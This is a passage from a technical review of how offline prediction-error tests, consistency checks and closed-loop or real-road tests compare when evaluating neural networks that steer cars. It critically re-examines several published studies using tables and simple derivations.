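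That is probably true, but road length affects every other result too. A car's maximum cross-track error cannot decrease as the drive continues, while its average prediction error can rise or fall. Longer roads would therefore tend to turn false alarms into agreements and agreed passes into misses.

Because there were almost no false alarms, the group concluded that large prediction errors always led to severe safety violations. This conclusion calls for caution, since most drives were unsafe whatever the offline result. The next table gives the share of unsafe drives among all scenarios, those the network passed offline, and those it failed offline.

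| Network | All scenarios | After an offline pass | After an offline failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 84% | 75% | 97% |
| Chauffeur | 80% | 76% | 100% |
| Komanda | 84% | 80% | 96% |

The offline test was right in 37–54% of scenarios, whereas predicting an unsafe drive every time, without looking at the frames, would have been right in 80–84%. Even if the offline failures had been spread randomly across scenarios, the three networks together would have had only about 12 false alarms on average.

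Two is clearly fewer than 12, so an offline failure was some evidence that a network would drive unsafely in simulation. For Autumn, the probability of getting at most one false alarm by chance is about 0.4%. The evidence is weaker for the other two networks, where the probability of such a result by chance is about 2.5% for Chauffeur and 6% for Komanda. An offline pass was very weak evidence of safe driving. After a pass, the share of unsafe drives was nine percentage points lower for Autumn and only four points lower for the other two.

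Results from mostly unsafe drives may not carry over to easier roads, where most drives are safe. Autumn failed the offline test in 36 of its 76 unsafe drives (47%) and in one of its 14 safe drives (7%). If these rates held in 1,000 scenarios where only 100 drives were unsafe, the offline test would flag about 47 unsafe drives and 64 safe ones, so more than half of its failures would be false alarms. The 7% comes from a single drive, though, and could be far off.

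Error accumulation explains how small errors can be dangerous. The group argues that it also explains why large errors never turned out to be harmless, but it does not rule out harmless large errors. In the car model, a steering error that swings by 5° twice a second barely moves the car. Harmless large errors may exist but be hard to find with only 14 to 18 safe drives per network.

### Looking for conditions where the offline test is enough

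Even an unreliable offline test could save time if engineers knew when to trust it. For example, if the two tests nearly always agreed on straight roads in dry weather, a team could run simulations only for other conditions. The group tried to learn from the data when the tests agreed, separately for each network.

The researchers first marked each of the 90 scenarios as "agree" or "disagree". A random forest, which combines many decision trees, then ranked the attributes by how much they helped predict the mark. The researchers kept six attributes for Autumn, four for Chauffeur and two for Komanda.

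Next, the researchers generated enough new scenarios to cover every combination of values for any three of the selected attributes. Komanda had only two selected attributes, so its scenarios covered every combination of those two. They gave the other attributes random values. The RIPPER algorithm then used the old and new scenarios to produce rules of the form "if the road is curved, the tests disagree".

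Some of these rules were based on few examples. One had an estimated accuracy of 70%, plus or minus 28 percentage points. The group kept generating scenarios that met each rule's condition until the margin of error fell to about 10 points. These extra runs helped bring the study's total to more than 700 scenarios.

| Network | Condition | Prediction | First accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
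| Autumn | Dashed line on the curb side | Disagree | 58% | 61% |
| Autumn | Curved road | Disagree | 88% | 95% |
| Autumn | Otherwise | Agree | 65% | 61% |
| Chauffeur | Fog lights on | Agree | 59% | 58% |
| Chauffeur | Straight road with "pavement" as the ground surface | Agree | 90% | 71% |
| Chauffeur | Curved road | Agree | 70% | 55% |
| Chauffeur | Otherwise | Disagree | 76% | 76% |
| Komanda | Rain and no buildings | Agree | 76% | 59% |
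| Komanda | Otherwise | Disagree | 69% | 67% |

After the extra scenarios were run, no rule that predicted agreement was more than 71% accurate. The two most promising "agree" rules fell from 90% to 71% and from 76% to 59%. Such drops are common when an algorithm picks the best-looking patterns from a small sample.

The only highly accurate rule predicts that the two tests will disagree. On curved roads, Autumn's offline and simulation results differed 95% of the time. Autumn was probably passing offline and then leaving its lane in simulation, since that was the pattern in nearly all of its disagreements in the original 90 scenarios. Engineers can use the rule to identify where simulation is essential, but not to decide where to skip it.

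The rules also have little in common across networks. The group suggests this reflects which part of the image each network uses. Buildings appear only in the rule for Komanda, the only network that uses the full image. Chauffeur is generally inaccurate on curves, so it tends to fail both tests there. These explanations are reasonable, but the group proposed them after seeing the rules, and with 32 attributes and 90 initial scenarios, some attributes could have been selected by chance.

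The tests also "agree" whether a network passes both or fails both, but the two results have different practical value. A team deciding whether to approve a network needs to know when it can trust an offline pass. Chauffeur's rule for curved roads is about failures in both tests, so it would not help with that.

The tables of counts suggest a simpler way to run fewer simulations. Across the three networks, 74 of the 76 offline failures led to unsafe drives. A team could have skipped those 76 simulations, 28% of the total, and assumed the drives were unsafe, which would have been wrong in two cases. The team would not have learned how the cars failed, and on easier roads it might have rejected many good drives. Still, this result is more useful than any of the learned rules.

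### The group's conclusions

Ul Haq and colleagues concluded that closed-loop testing is preferable for networks that steer a car, and that offline results cannot reduce the resources it requires in practice. They urged researchers and engineers to put more effort into closed-loop tests and called for less resource-intensive ways to run them. Most of the testing methods they surveyed worked only offline.

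The group's advice not to rely on an offline pass is well supported for these three networks. It also applies its findings to all networks in automated driving whose outputs affect their later inputs. The theory of accumulating errors gives some reason to expect offline tests to miss failures in such systems, but three steering networks from one contest cannot show how common such misses are in networks that also brake, or that plan a path.

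The group makes an exception for networks that only warn the driver. Such a network doesn't move the car, so they expect offline and closed-loop results to be similar and consider offline testing sufficient. That holds only while the driver ignores the warnings, because responding to one changes the car's path and the images the network receives next.

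## Whether averaging and mismatched labels explain the disagreement

In 2023, Stocco and colleagues repeated the comparison with a small model car and got nearly the opposite result. Ul Haq and colleagues had found that about two thirds of unsafe drives came after a passed offline test. In the replication, errors on individual frames exposed at least 16 of every 18 failures. Stocco and colleagues attributed the earlier result to how Ul Haq and colleagues had averaged errors and chosen labels. But the replication measured errors on frames from the last seconds before the car left the track, which an ordinary offline test does not include.

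### The two objections

Stocco and colleagues argued that the labels in the original study were a poor guide to what the network should have done. The labels recorded the steering of an autopilot that knew the exact shape of the road. The autopilot stayed in its lane while the network drifted, so the two cars had increasingly different views, especially just before a failure.

The other objection is that Ul Haq and colleagues averaged errors over the whole scenario. If a car drives well for most of the road and badly at the end, the good stretch can pull the average below the threshold. Suppose a drive lasts 165 frames, and the network is off by 0.03 on the first 102 and by 0.2 on the last 63. On this scale, 1 stands for 25° and the threshold is 0.1. The average over the whole drive is 0.095, so the network passes even though its error over the last 63 frames is twice the threshold.

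Both objections apply only partly to the original study. The labels in the offline test were correct for their frames, because labels and frames came from the same autopilot drive. The test had no frames from the places where the car later went under the network's control, but that is true of any offline test. Averaging can't explain the published example, in which the error stayed below 1° on every frame.

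### A model car and its simulated twin

The replication used the Donkey Car, an open-source kit that turns a radio-controlled car into a self-driving one. The track was 11 m long and 52 cm wide, printed on a mat, and the kit's simulator had a matching copy. The car followed the middle of the road at up to 1.4 m/s, and its camera took 21 frames per second. A drive failed when the centre of the car was more than 26 cm (half the track's width) from the middle of the track.

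The simulator logs the car's position. For the physical car, a separate neural network estimated the position from the camera image. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) tested this method on the same type of car and track and found an average error of 2.34 cm, which is small compared with 26 cm.

The driving networks were again called Autumn and Chauffeur, but the group built its own versions. It lists only convolutional, dropout and fully connected layers for them, which suggests that, unlike the originals, they processed each image separately. The group trained one copy of each network for the simulator and one for the physical car, using human-driven laps that included recoveries from near the edge. All four networks could then drive the track without leaving it.

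To make the networks fail, the group altered the camera images during the drive in 18 ways, including noise, blur, fog, changes in brightness and loss of resolution. Each of the four networks drove one failing lap with each alteration, for a total of 72 failing laps. Each network also drove one lap with unaltered images, from which the group took 18 safe cases for comparison.

Stocco and colleagues also re-examined whether simulated images can stand in for real ones. Ul Haq and colleagues had paired real and simulated sequences by steering angle, although the images looked quite different. Stocco and colleagues obtained the data for 31 of the 92 pairs. The errors on real and simulated images differed significantly in 30 pairs for Autumn and 24 for Chauffeur. The group then recorded 31 sequences on its own track and used a neural network to redraw them in the simulator's style. With these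 pairs, the differences were not significant in 17 to 26 of the 31 sequences, depending on the driving network. But a redrawn photograph keeps the real road and the car's real position, so this check provides little evidence about images that a simulator makes from scratch.

### Windows and borrowed labels

To compare the two kinds of test, the group found the frame in which the car left the track and used the three seconds before it, or 63 frames, as the "pre-failure window". The group chose three seconds in preliminary experiments, as a reasonable length for such a short track.

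To label each frame in the window, the group divided the track into five sectors and searched the training images from the frame's sector for the most similar one. The human driver's steering angle for that image became the label. If the network's steering differed from these labels by an average of 0.1 or more, the case counted as an offline failure.

The measure of similarity was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images. For patches x and y, its usual form is

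SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂))

where μ is the average brightness of a patch, σ² is its variance, σₓᵧ is the covariance of the two patches, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. The covariance is high when light and dark areas fall in the same places, so the index depends more on the layout of a scene than a pixel-by-pixel difference would.

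The recoveries in the training data matter because a frame that shows the car near the edge can match a training image taken there and labelled with a turn back towards the middle.

The group reports that it found a match for every frame. But this kind of search always returns the most similar image, even if the two are not very alike, and the paper gives no similarity scores. It also doesn't state whether the search used the altered images or the originals. Fog and blur weaken the patterns that SSIM measures, so matches based on altered images would be less reliable.

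The threshold of 0.1 came from the original study, where it meant 2.5°. But in one passage, Stocco and colleagues equate a steering value of 1.0 with 16°, which would make the threshold 1.6°.

### How many failures each method missed

The group also re-ran the whole-scenario method on the simulated car. The Donkey Car software has no autopilot, so a person drove a reference lap.

| Method | Network | Car | Failures missed | False alarms |
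|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window and similar images | Autumn | Simulated | 2 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Window and similar images | Chauffeur | Simulated | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Window and similar images | Autumn | Physical | 2 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| Window and similar images | Chauffeur | Physical | 2 of 18 | 5 of 18 |
| Whole scenario | Autumn | Simulated | 11 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Whole scenario | Chauffeur | Simulated | 9 of 18 | 0 of 18 |

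These counts come from the paper's tables, which do not always match its text. According to the text, there were no misses for Chauffeur on the physical car. The table's column totals agree, but the cell for that case contains a two. In the re-run, the tests disagreed in 50% of cases for Autumn and 22% for Chauffeur according to the text, but in 11 of 36 (31%) and 9 of 36 (25%) according to the tables. The overall result is the same with either set of figures.

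On the simulated car, the whole-scenario method missed 20 of 36 failures and the new method missed 2. The networks and the failures were the same, so the choice of method made a large difference. The re-run also reproduced Ul Haq and colleagues' pattern of many misses and no false alarms.

It is harder to tell which of the two changes was responsible, because the group introduced the window and the new labels together and did not report results for either alone. The window may have contributed little. The 72 failing laps contain 4,665 images, an average of 65 each. If that count covers the complete laps, the average lap was barely longer than the 63-frame window. The window would then have excluded little good driving, and most of the improvement would have to come from the labels. If the count covers only the frames around each failure, this inference doesn't hold.

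### Larger errors and larger failures

The failures in the replication may also have been easier to detect than those in the original study. A technical report on the same experiments, *Model vs System Level Testing of Autonomous Driving* (2023), gives figures for one simulated drive in fog, with Chauffeur steering. A cross-track error of 2.2 marks the edge of the track.

| Network's steering | Cross-track error |
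|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 0.00 | −0.08 |
| 0.21 | −0.40 |
| 0.62 | −0.73 |
| 0.85 | −2.13 |
| 0.81 | −2.39 (off the track) |

By the end, the network was steering at more than 80% of the maximum. In *Mind the Gap!*, positive steering values mean right turns and negative cross-track errors mean the car is on the right of the road. If the same convention applies here, the car left the track on the side the network was steering towards. This is very different from the small errors in Ul Haq and colleagues' published example.

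Small errors could also have taken the model car off the track. A 2.7 m wheelbase at 1:16 scale is about 17 cm. In the simple car model, a constant steering error of 0.3° at 1.4 m/s would move the car 26 cm in three seconds, and a three-second window would have missed the error. The 72 drives evidently contained few failures of this kind. Altering the images probably led to larger and more sudden errors, although the study did not compare causes of failure.

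The replication also used a more lenient limit for a failed drive. Its limit of 26 cm at 1:16 scale corresponds to about 4.2 m on a full-size road, while Ul Haq and colleagues counted a drive as unsafe from 1.05 m. A car that strays the equivalent of 2 m and comes back would count as unsafe in the original study but safe in the replication.

The fog example also bears on whether small errors add up or the network steers worse once the car is out of position. Stocco and colleagues report that errors accumulated in most of the sequences that led to a failure. But a high average error over the window doesn't show whether the bad steering or the bad position came first. Near the edge, the label is likely to be a sharp turn back, so a network that keeps going straight has a large error there. Part of the average may therefore result from a failure already under way. Plotting the signed error against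 the car's position, frame by frame, would help separate the two explanations.

### Safe driving with large errors

On the physical car, the offline test raised false alarms in 9 of 36 safe cases. Stocco and colleagues looked at Autumn's four false alarms and describe three kinds of difference between the network and the human driver:

- **Less steering.** The human came out of a bend fast and had to correct on the straight. The network steered almost straight ahead.
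- **Harder steering.** In a right-hand bend, the human steered at about 0.6, while the network steered at nearly 1.0, the maximum.
- **Earlier steering.** The network began a left turn a few frames before the human did.

The car stayed on the track each time. The label records what one person did at one moment, and other ways of driving the same stretch can be just as safe.

Harder steering can be harmless for the same reason as rapid oscillation on a straight road. Suppose the human holds 0.6 through a bend, while the network switches rapidly between 1.0 and 0.2, spending half the time at each. The network's average steering is also 0.6, so the car turns about as far, but every frame has an error of 0.4, four times the threshold. Rapid switching is only one possible explanation for the false alarms. It is plausible for the physical car because Stocco and colleagues observed in *Mind the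 Gap!* that the physical cars took less smooth paths than the simulated ones, with sharper angles and more frequent steering changes.

Taking each label from a single image probably adds to the problem, since the label then includes any momentary jerk of the human's hand. Averaging the labels of several similar images would smooth out such jerks, but it would not remove lasting differences in driving style, such as a network that always turns early.

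Ul Haq and colleagues concluded that large prediction errors always led to unsafe driving, but few of their drives were safe. The replication was designed so that half its cases were safe, and on the physical car, large but harmless errors were easy to find. This is good evidence that their conclusion does not hold in general.

The false alarms would also matter more in practice than the agreement rates suggest. For the two physical networks together, the offline test caught 32 of 36 failures and wrongly flagged a quarter of the safe cases. At those rates, the test would raise about 89 correct alarms and 225 false ones in 1,000 drives with 100 failures. The rates are uncertain because all the safe cases for the physical car came from two laps.

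### A window that needs a failure first

To place the window, the tester has to know when the car left the track, and the frames in the window come from that same drive. The tester can therefore calculate this offline score only after the closed-loop result is known.

The replication therefore shows that failures usually show up in the errors on the frames before them, provided those frames have suitable labels. This fits the bound that Ross and colleagues proved for errors on the states the policy itself reaches. The replication doesn't show that a test on frames recorded in advance would have predicted the failures, so it supports a narrower claim than its agreement rates suggest.

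A fairer test of prediction would apply the same procedure to every drive without using the outcome. The tester could slide a three-second window along each drive from the start and count how many alarms the frame errors triggered before a failure and how many they triggered when no failure followed. The network would still have to drive, but the test could show whether frame errors give an early warning.

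The published counts don't show how well that would work, because every failure involved altered images and every safe case involved unaltered ones. A program that ignored the steering and only detected whether an image had been altered would have classified all 36 cases correctly for each network. A high prediction error might likewise indicate fog or blur more than danger.

The replication could have included harder safe cases, because altered images do not always cause a failure. *Mind the Gap!* tested each network on 95 laps with altered images in each environment, using 19 alterations at five strengths. Its Chauffeur completed 32 of these laps in the simulator and 27 on the physical track without leaving the road. In another 17 simulated laps and 2 physical ones, it left the road but recovered and finished. Laps like these would show whether the prediction error can distinguish a network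 that copes with fog from one that doesn't. The replication's safe cases also included no near misses, in which a car drifts almost to the edge and then returns.

The 18 safe cases from each lap are also much weaker evidence than 18 separate drives would be. At 1.4 m/s, a lap takes about eight seconds, or 165 frames, which is enough for only two non-overlapping windows of 63 frames. If the car drove at about that speed, the safe cases must have overlapped heavily or been much shorter than the failing ones. The paper doesn't explain how the group divided the laps.

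Frames from a failed drive are still useful for finding out what went wrong. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to planning modules, which choose the car's path. The tool records the messages between modules during a closed-loop test, reconstructs the planner's inputs and runs the planner alone. The collisions had to happen in full simulations first, but these smaller tests then detected the same 658 and cut the time needed to reproduce a failure by 44–78%.

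A team could make the replication's test truly offline by altering stored frames before any drive and measuring the errors on them. However, the 2026 study with a full-size vehicle gives reason to doubt that such a test would predict much.

### How the group treats offline tests elsewhere

Stocco and colleagues concluded that their results justify further research on offline testing, and that companies can reduce risk by investing in early tests. They added that tests on real roads remain necessary. Their previous study, *Mind the Gap!*, was less favourable to offline testing. On unaltered laps, the networks' steering angles had statistically similar distributions in the simulator and on the physical track, but the cars' positions on the road did not. The group concluded that offline testing alone "is not a viable option".

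These positions are compatible if offline tests are only a first step, which is how later work involving members of the group uses them. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) first compares prediction errors across simulators to build confidence in a network, then uses driving tests to study failures. Stocco's summer-school lecture *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) described offline tests as quick and cheap, and closed-loop tests as time-consuming but more realistic.

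The replication has not ended the dispute over whether the two tests agree. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of differences between simulation and reality. The survey, which Stocco co-authored, still states that offline and closed-loop tests can disagree about which inputs cause failures.

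## Consistency checks on altered images compared with actual driving

Consistency checks compare a network's outputs with each other instead of with labels. Researchers have used them to report thousands of driving errors without driving a car. When a group in Munich altered the sensor data of a full-size car on a public street, the change in a network's output only roughly predicted whether the car would finish the route.

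### How the checks judge a network

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, built a tool that adds rain, fog, blur and other changes to recorded frames. The tool relies on a metamorphic relation, a rule about how a program's output should respond to a known change in its input. For rain, the rule is that the steering should stay the same. If f(x) is the network's steering angle for image x, and t(x) is the altered image, then

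f(t(x)) = f(x)

No real network meets this rule exactly, and a car can tolerate small differences. The group therefore used a looser rule:

(θᵢ − f(t(xᵢ)))² ≤ λ × MSE

Here θᵢ is the human driver's steering on the original frame, MSE is the network's mean squared error on all the original frames, and λ is a number the tester chooses. A low λ produces many false positives, while a high λ causes the test to miss real errors. The main results use λ = 5.

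The looser rule still needs the original frame's label, which it reuses for the altered frame. It also allows larger errors from worse networks. If one network's errors on the original frames are twice as large as another's, it is allowed to be off by twice as many degrees on the altered frames.

The size of the tolerance is uncertain. The paper reports a mean squared error of 0.06 for Chauffeur, which gives a tolerance of √(5 × 0.06) = 0.55, or about 14° on the contest's scale. But Udacity reported a nearly identical figure, 0.058, for Chauffeur's root mean squared error. If the paper's table mislabels root mean squared errors as mean squared errors, the tolerance is only about 3.4°.

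Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, objected that the weather in these images was unrealistic. The rain consisted of lines drawn over a dry scene, whereas real rain also wets the camera and blurs the view. A network may fail on such an image because the image is unrealistic. They instead trained an image-generating network on frames from online videos of heavy snow and hard rain, then used it to redraw the Udacity frames. Their check needs no labels and flags a frame if the steering angle changes by more than a fixed bound of 10°, 20°, 30° or 40°.

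*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) compared different networks with each other. The driving networks it tested were three variants of DAVE-2. The tool starts from a frame on which the networks agree, then changes the lighting or covers parts of the image until one network disagrees with the rest. It calculates how each pixel affects the outputs and uses this to search for changes that cause disagreement, instead of trying changes at random.

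### Errors counted on frames

None of these three studies let a network drive, even in simulation. The 6,339 "erroneous behaviors" that Tian and colleagues reported are altered images on which a network's output broke the rule. Of these, 4,112 (65%) came from one network, Rambo, on foggy images. Pei and colleagues started from 2,000 frames for each of their networks and found 1,720, 1,866 and 1,930 images that caused disagreement.

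In the paper's best-known example, a network steers left on one image and right on a slightly darker version. The paper describes the second case as a crash into the guardrail, but this is an inference from a single frame. A crash would depend on how long the network kept steering right and how it steered as the guardrail came closer.

The counts also depend heavily on the tolerance. The table gives the number of errors the DeepTest study reported across its three networks. "Simple alterations" include blur, brightness changes and small rotations.

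| λ | Simple alterations | Fog | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 |
| 5 | 330 | 4,448 | 741 |
| 10 | 3 | 2,801 | 63 |

For the simple alterations, the group counted only those that left the network's average error close to its original value (within 0.03 in this table). They wanted to exclude alterations that change the correct steering, such as large rotations. But the average error also rises when the correct steering stays the same and the network steers badly, so the filter may have removed some of the alterations that harmed the networks most.

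The group inspected the cases reported at λ = 5 and judged 130 of them to be false positives, though they describe this inspection as subjective. They could identify steering that looked safe in a picture, but they could not tell when steering that looked wrong would have been harmless on the road.

In the DeepRoad study, the number of frames flagged for Autumn in rain was 5,279 at every bound from 10° to 40°, so the steering changed by more than 40° in all of them. Over the same range, the number fell from 710 to 71 for Chauffeur and from 656 to 0 for Rwightman, another contest entry. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn did badly because it has no memory of earlier frames.

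Another explanation is that Autumn steers by the apparent motion between frames. The image generator redraws each frame separately, so the added rain may shift between frames and look like motion. In that case, Autumn's count reflects how the images were made more than how Autumn would handle real rain. DeepRoad raised the same objection to DeepTest.

### Alterations that change the right answer

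Lambertenghi and colleagues excluded rotated, sheared and mirrored images from their 2025 simulator study because a consistency check is valid only if altering the image leaves the correct steering angle unchanged. They also excluded images redrawn by generative networks, which can distort a scene unrealistically. DeepTest had used shearing and rotations of up to 30°, and DeepRoad had relied entirely on generated images.

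Sideways shifts are a particular problem for these checks, because NVIDIA's group used shifted images to teach DAVE-2 to steer back to its lane. Tian and colleagues shifted images by 10 to 100 pixels and expected the steering to stay nearly the same. A network trained in NVIDIA's way should fail this check, because the steering corrections that keep the car in its lane count as errors. A network that ignores the shift passes, but may be unable to correct its position. Tian and colleagues' examples of false positives include an image shifted by 50 pixels.

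### Altered sensor data in a full-size car

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco tested how well offline changes predict real driving in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*. They collected 72 alterations, 41 for camera images and 31 for LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. The camera system was a steering network modelled on DAVE-2. The LiDAR system had separate modules for detecting objects in the point cloud, planning a path around them, and following that path.

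The offline test used a 128-second recording with 3,840 images and 640 point clouds. The group applied each alteration at five severities for the camera and three for LiDAR. They compared the steering network's output on the altered images with its output on the originals, so the MSE measures consistency rather than agreement with a human driver. For LiDAR, they measured the share of originally detected objects that the system still detected after the alteration.

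The group then altered the live sensor data while a Volkswagen Passat drove itself at 20 km/h on a public street with bends, parked cars and no lane markings. Some alterations took too long to compute during a drive, which left 36 for the camera and 20 for LiDAR. The group first tried each alteration at its highest severity and moved to a lower one only if the drive failed.

The table shows camera alterations whose offline and road results point in opposite directions.

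| Camera alteration | Average MSE | Highest MSE at any severity | Drive at the highest severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-pass filter (keeps fine detail, removes broad light and dark areas) | 0.10 | 0.10 | Collision after 96% of the route |
| Pixelation | 0.10 | 0.39 | Oversteered after 72% of the route |
| Glass blur | 0.23 | 0.50 | Oversteered |
| Histogram equalization (spreads out the brightness values) | 0.65 | 1.30 | Finished |
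| Edges drawn over the image | 0.65 | 0.81 | Finished |
| Raindrops | 0.80 | 1.88 | Finished |

The group equates a deviation of 3.14 with half a turn of the steering wheel, so these are steering-wheel angles in radians. The car crashed when the MSE was 0.10, which corresponds to a typical change of about 18°, but finished when it was 0.80, or about 51°. In an ordinary car, those changes are roughly 1.2° and 3.4° at the front wheels.

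The high-pass filter changed the steering by almost the same amount at every severity, but the car finished at severity four and hit an obstacle at severity five. The offline score cannot explain this difference, which may be due to chance.

### One run per setting

The group evidently drove each combination of alteration and severity only once, since they report 119 runs on the vehicle for this part of the study and list about that many outcomes. A car that collides after 96% of the route could well finish on a second attempt, so no single pair in the table is strong evidence.

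Results for all 36 camera alterations are more reliable than the pairs. The next table groups them by average MSE.

| Average MSE | Alterations driven | Failed at the highest severity |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.2 to 1 | 12 | 7 |
| Below 0.2 | 18 | 2 |

Very large changes in steering always led to a failed drive, and small ones seldom did, but the offline score was of little use for changes in between. The rank correlation between offline MSE and failure rate was 0.56, somewhat higher than the correlations of about 0.4 that Ul Haq found between prediction error and cross-track error in simulation.

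Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco are more pessimistic, partly because the five combinations with the largest offline change included none of the five with the highest failure rate on the road. That comparison is hard to interpret because each combination was run only once, so its failure rate can only be 0% or 100%. About 36 failed camera drives therefore tie for the highest rate, and the study gives no rule for choosing five of them.

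Their conclusion that offline results give limited guidance still holds for the middle group. The 2023 replication that Stocco co-wrote found instead that frame errors revealed most failures, but those errors came from the failed drives themselves.

The average may also hide where on the route a change occurs. Most camera failures occurred in a few places, including the start, a bend halfway along and the parked cars just after it. The offline score gives a 20° change at the steering wheel the same weight on an open stretch, where it may be harmless, as beside a parked car, where it may cause a collision.

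Artificial raindrops at the highest severity did not make the network fail. But when the same network later drove three times with real raindrops on the windscreen, it failed each time, after 35–61% of the route. The comparison is loose because these drives took place on another day and on a longer version of the route, but it suggests that even a closed-loop test with altered images can miss a danger that the alteration is supposed to represent.

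### LiDAR alterations

For LiDAR, the offline score hardly separated safe alterations from dangerous ones. Of the 20 alterations the group tested in driving, 16 caused at least one failure. The table shows some of the contrasts.

| LiDAR alteration | Detections kept, on average | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Thinning out points, version from the MultiCorrupt library | 73.9% | Finished at the highest severity |
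| Thinning out points, version from the 3D-Corruptions-AD library | 96.7% | Two collisions, then finished |
| Impulse noise on the whole point cloud | 96.5% | Failed at all three severities |
| Uniform noise on detected objects only | 97.0% | Collided at all three severities |
| Removing patches of detected objects | 97.4% | Finished at the highest severity |

The alterations in the last two rows differ by less than half a percentage point offline, but one caused three collisions and the other caused none. Of the two ways of thinning the point cloud, the car performed better with the one that removed more detections, which is the reverse of the expected result.

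The group says three alterations had strong offline effects but did no harm on the road. Only the one in the first row of the table fits that description. The other two kept 94.4% and 97.4% of detections, about as many as several alterations that caused collisions. These two instead show that similar offline scores can go with opposite results on the road.

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco attribute many of the LiDAR failures to flickering, in which parked vehicles vanished from the system's detections for a few frames. In successful drives, the system still detected vehicles within five metres at least 94% of the time. But if a car disappears from the detections even for a moment, the path planner may plan a path through it, and repeated changes can keep the planner from settling on any path. An average over all frames does not show whether the missing detections were scattered or came at a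 critical moment.

### Noise inside a modular system

A modular system can also tolerate errors. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *MoDitector*, tested Pylot, an open driving system, in the CARLA simulator. Pylot's perception module draws boxes around objects, its prediction module forecasts where they will go, and its planning module chooses the car's path. The group took 100 scenarios that Pylot normally completed, added random noise to the output of one module at a time, and repeated each experiment three times.

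| Module | Limits on the noise | Share of scenarios that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 10%, 20%, 50% of box size or position | 3%, 4%, 19% |
| Prediction | 0.1 m, 0.5 m, 1 m | 1%, 17%, 45% |
| Planning | 0.1 m, 0.2 m, 0.5 m | 3%, 15%, 31% |

The paper prints 6% for medium perception noise, but its three repeats average 4%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that module errors alone do not effectively cause system failures unless they are extreme. That is accurate for the smallest noise levels and for medium noise in perception, but it understates the effect of medium noise in the other two modules, which made about one scenario in six fail. For planning, medium noise moved points on the path by no more than 20 cm.

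The group points out that many errors concern things that do not matter for the drive. Missing a distant vehicle that never comes near the car's path, for example, has no effect. The type of noise probably helped as well, because random errors tend to cancel out over time, as they do in steering, while errors in a consistent direction may not. A real perception module that places every cyclist half a metre too far to the right could cause more trouble than these figures suggest.

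With the largest perception noise, the failure rate on the same 100 scenarios was 29%, 9% and 18% in the three repeats. If results for 100 scenarios can vary that much, a single drive on a real street is weak evidence about any one setting.

### Why a consistent network can leave the road

Consider a network that always outputs zero. For every image and every alteration,

f(t(x)) − f(x) = 0 − 0 = 0

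so it passes every check that compares its outputs with each other, however strict the bound. On a bend with a radius of 50 m, a car that goes straight on is 1 m out of position after about 10 m. At 20 km/h, that takes less than two seconds.

DeepTest's looser rule uses the human driver's labels, so it would flag this network on some frames, but always on fewer than one in five. With λ = 5, a flagged frame must have a squared error more than five times the network's average squared error. If a fifth of the frames had errors that large, the average would be higher than it is. The same limit applies to a network that constantly steers hard left.

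A network can pass more consistency checks while driving worse. Halving all of its steering outputs halves the difference between its outputs for the original and altered images, so it passes more checks, but it also takes every bend half as sharply.

A network can also be consistent on recorded frames and still control the car less well. Suppose fog weakens a network's correction from 1° to 0.25° per metre of displacement and leaves its bias at 0.5°. On frames recorded from the lane centre, the network outputs 0.5° with or without fog, so it is perfectly consistent. But in the car model, the fog makes the car settle 2 m from the centre instead of 0.5 m. This may be one reason why mild offline changes sometimes accompanied failed drives on the Munich group's street, though the study did not measure how the network steered from different positions.

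Checks between networks have a similar gap. Suppose two networks are both wrong by a shared amount s, and each also has an error of its own, e₁ or e₂. If θ is the right angle, the difference between their outputs is

(θ + s + e₁) − (θ + s + e₂) = e₁ − e₂

A consistency check cannot reveal a shared error, however large it is. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a mistake that all the networks make, but they consider such a mistake unlikely because developers mostly build and train their networks independently.

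Their own driving networks do not fit that argument. All three were variants of DAVE-2 trained on the same Udacity data. If those recordings contain few recoveries from the edge of the lane, all three may fail to learn to steer back, and their outputs could match closely as the car drifts off the road.

### Why an inconsistent network can stay on the road

Suppose fog makes a network's steering swing by 5° to each side twice a second. If the check allows a deviation of at most 2.5°, the network fails it on two thirds of frames. But in the car model, these swings move the car only about 1.4 cm to either side.

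Histogram equalization had a similar effect on the Munich group's car. The car reached the end of the route, but its steering was more restless than in any other successful drive with a camera alteration, at more than twice the typical level. In the 2025 study by Lambertenghi and colleagues, a change in white balance raised the car's side-to-side jitter in the Udacity simulator from about 3% to 30% of the lane width, but the car still finished 47 of 50 drives.

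Consistency is therefore not sufficient for safe driving, as the constant network proves, nor necessary, as a harmless oscillation proves. Neither example shows how often real networks behave in these ways. The best evidence on that so far is the Munich study, which used only one car on one street.

### What a failed check establishes

A failed check does prove something, provided the alteration leaves the right answer unchanged. Let d be the difference between the network's outputs on the two versions of a frame, and θ the right angle. Then

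d ≤ |f(x) − θ| + |f(t(x)) − θ|

so at least one of the two outputs is wrong by d/2 or more. If the check flags a change of 40°, the network is off by at least 20° on one of the images, and nobody needs a label to know it. The same inequality applies to two networks that disagree about one image, though it does not identify the one at fault.

More than one steering angle is usually acceptable, which weakens the result. If two outputs differ by d and any angle within a range of width w is acceptable, at least one output lies (d − w)/2 or more outside that range. With d = 5° and w = 4°, this minimum error is only half a degree.

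A failed check means the network's prediction error is at least a certain size, but a passed check doesn't limit how large the error could be. Prediction error is itself a weak guide to where the car would go.

### Consistency checks as bug-finders

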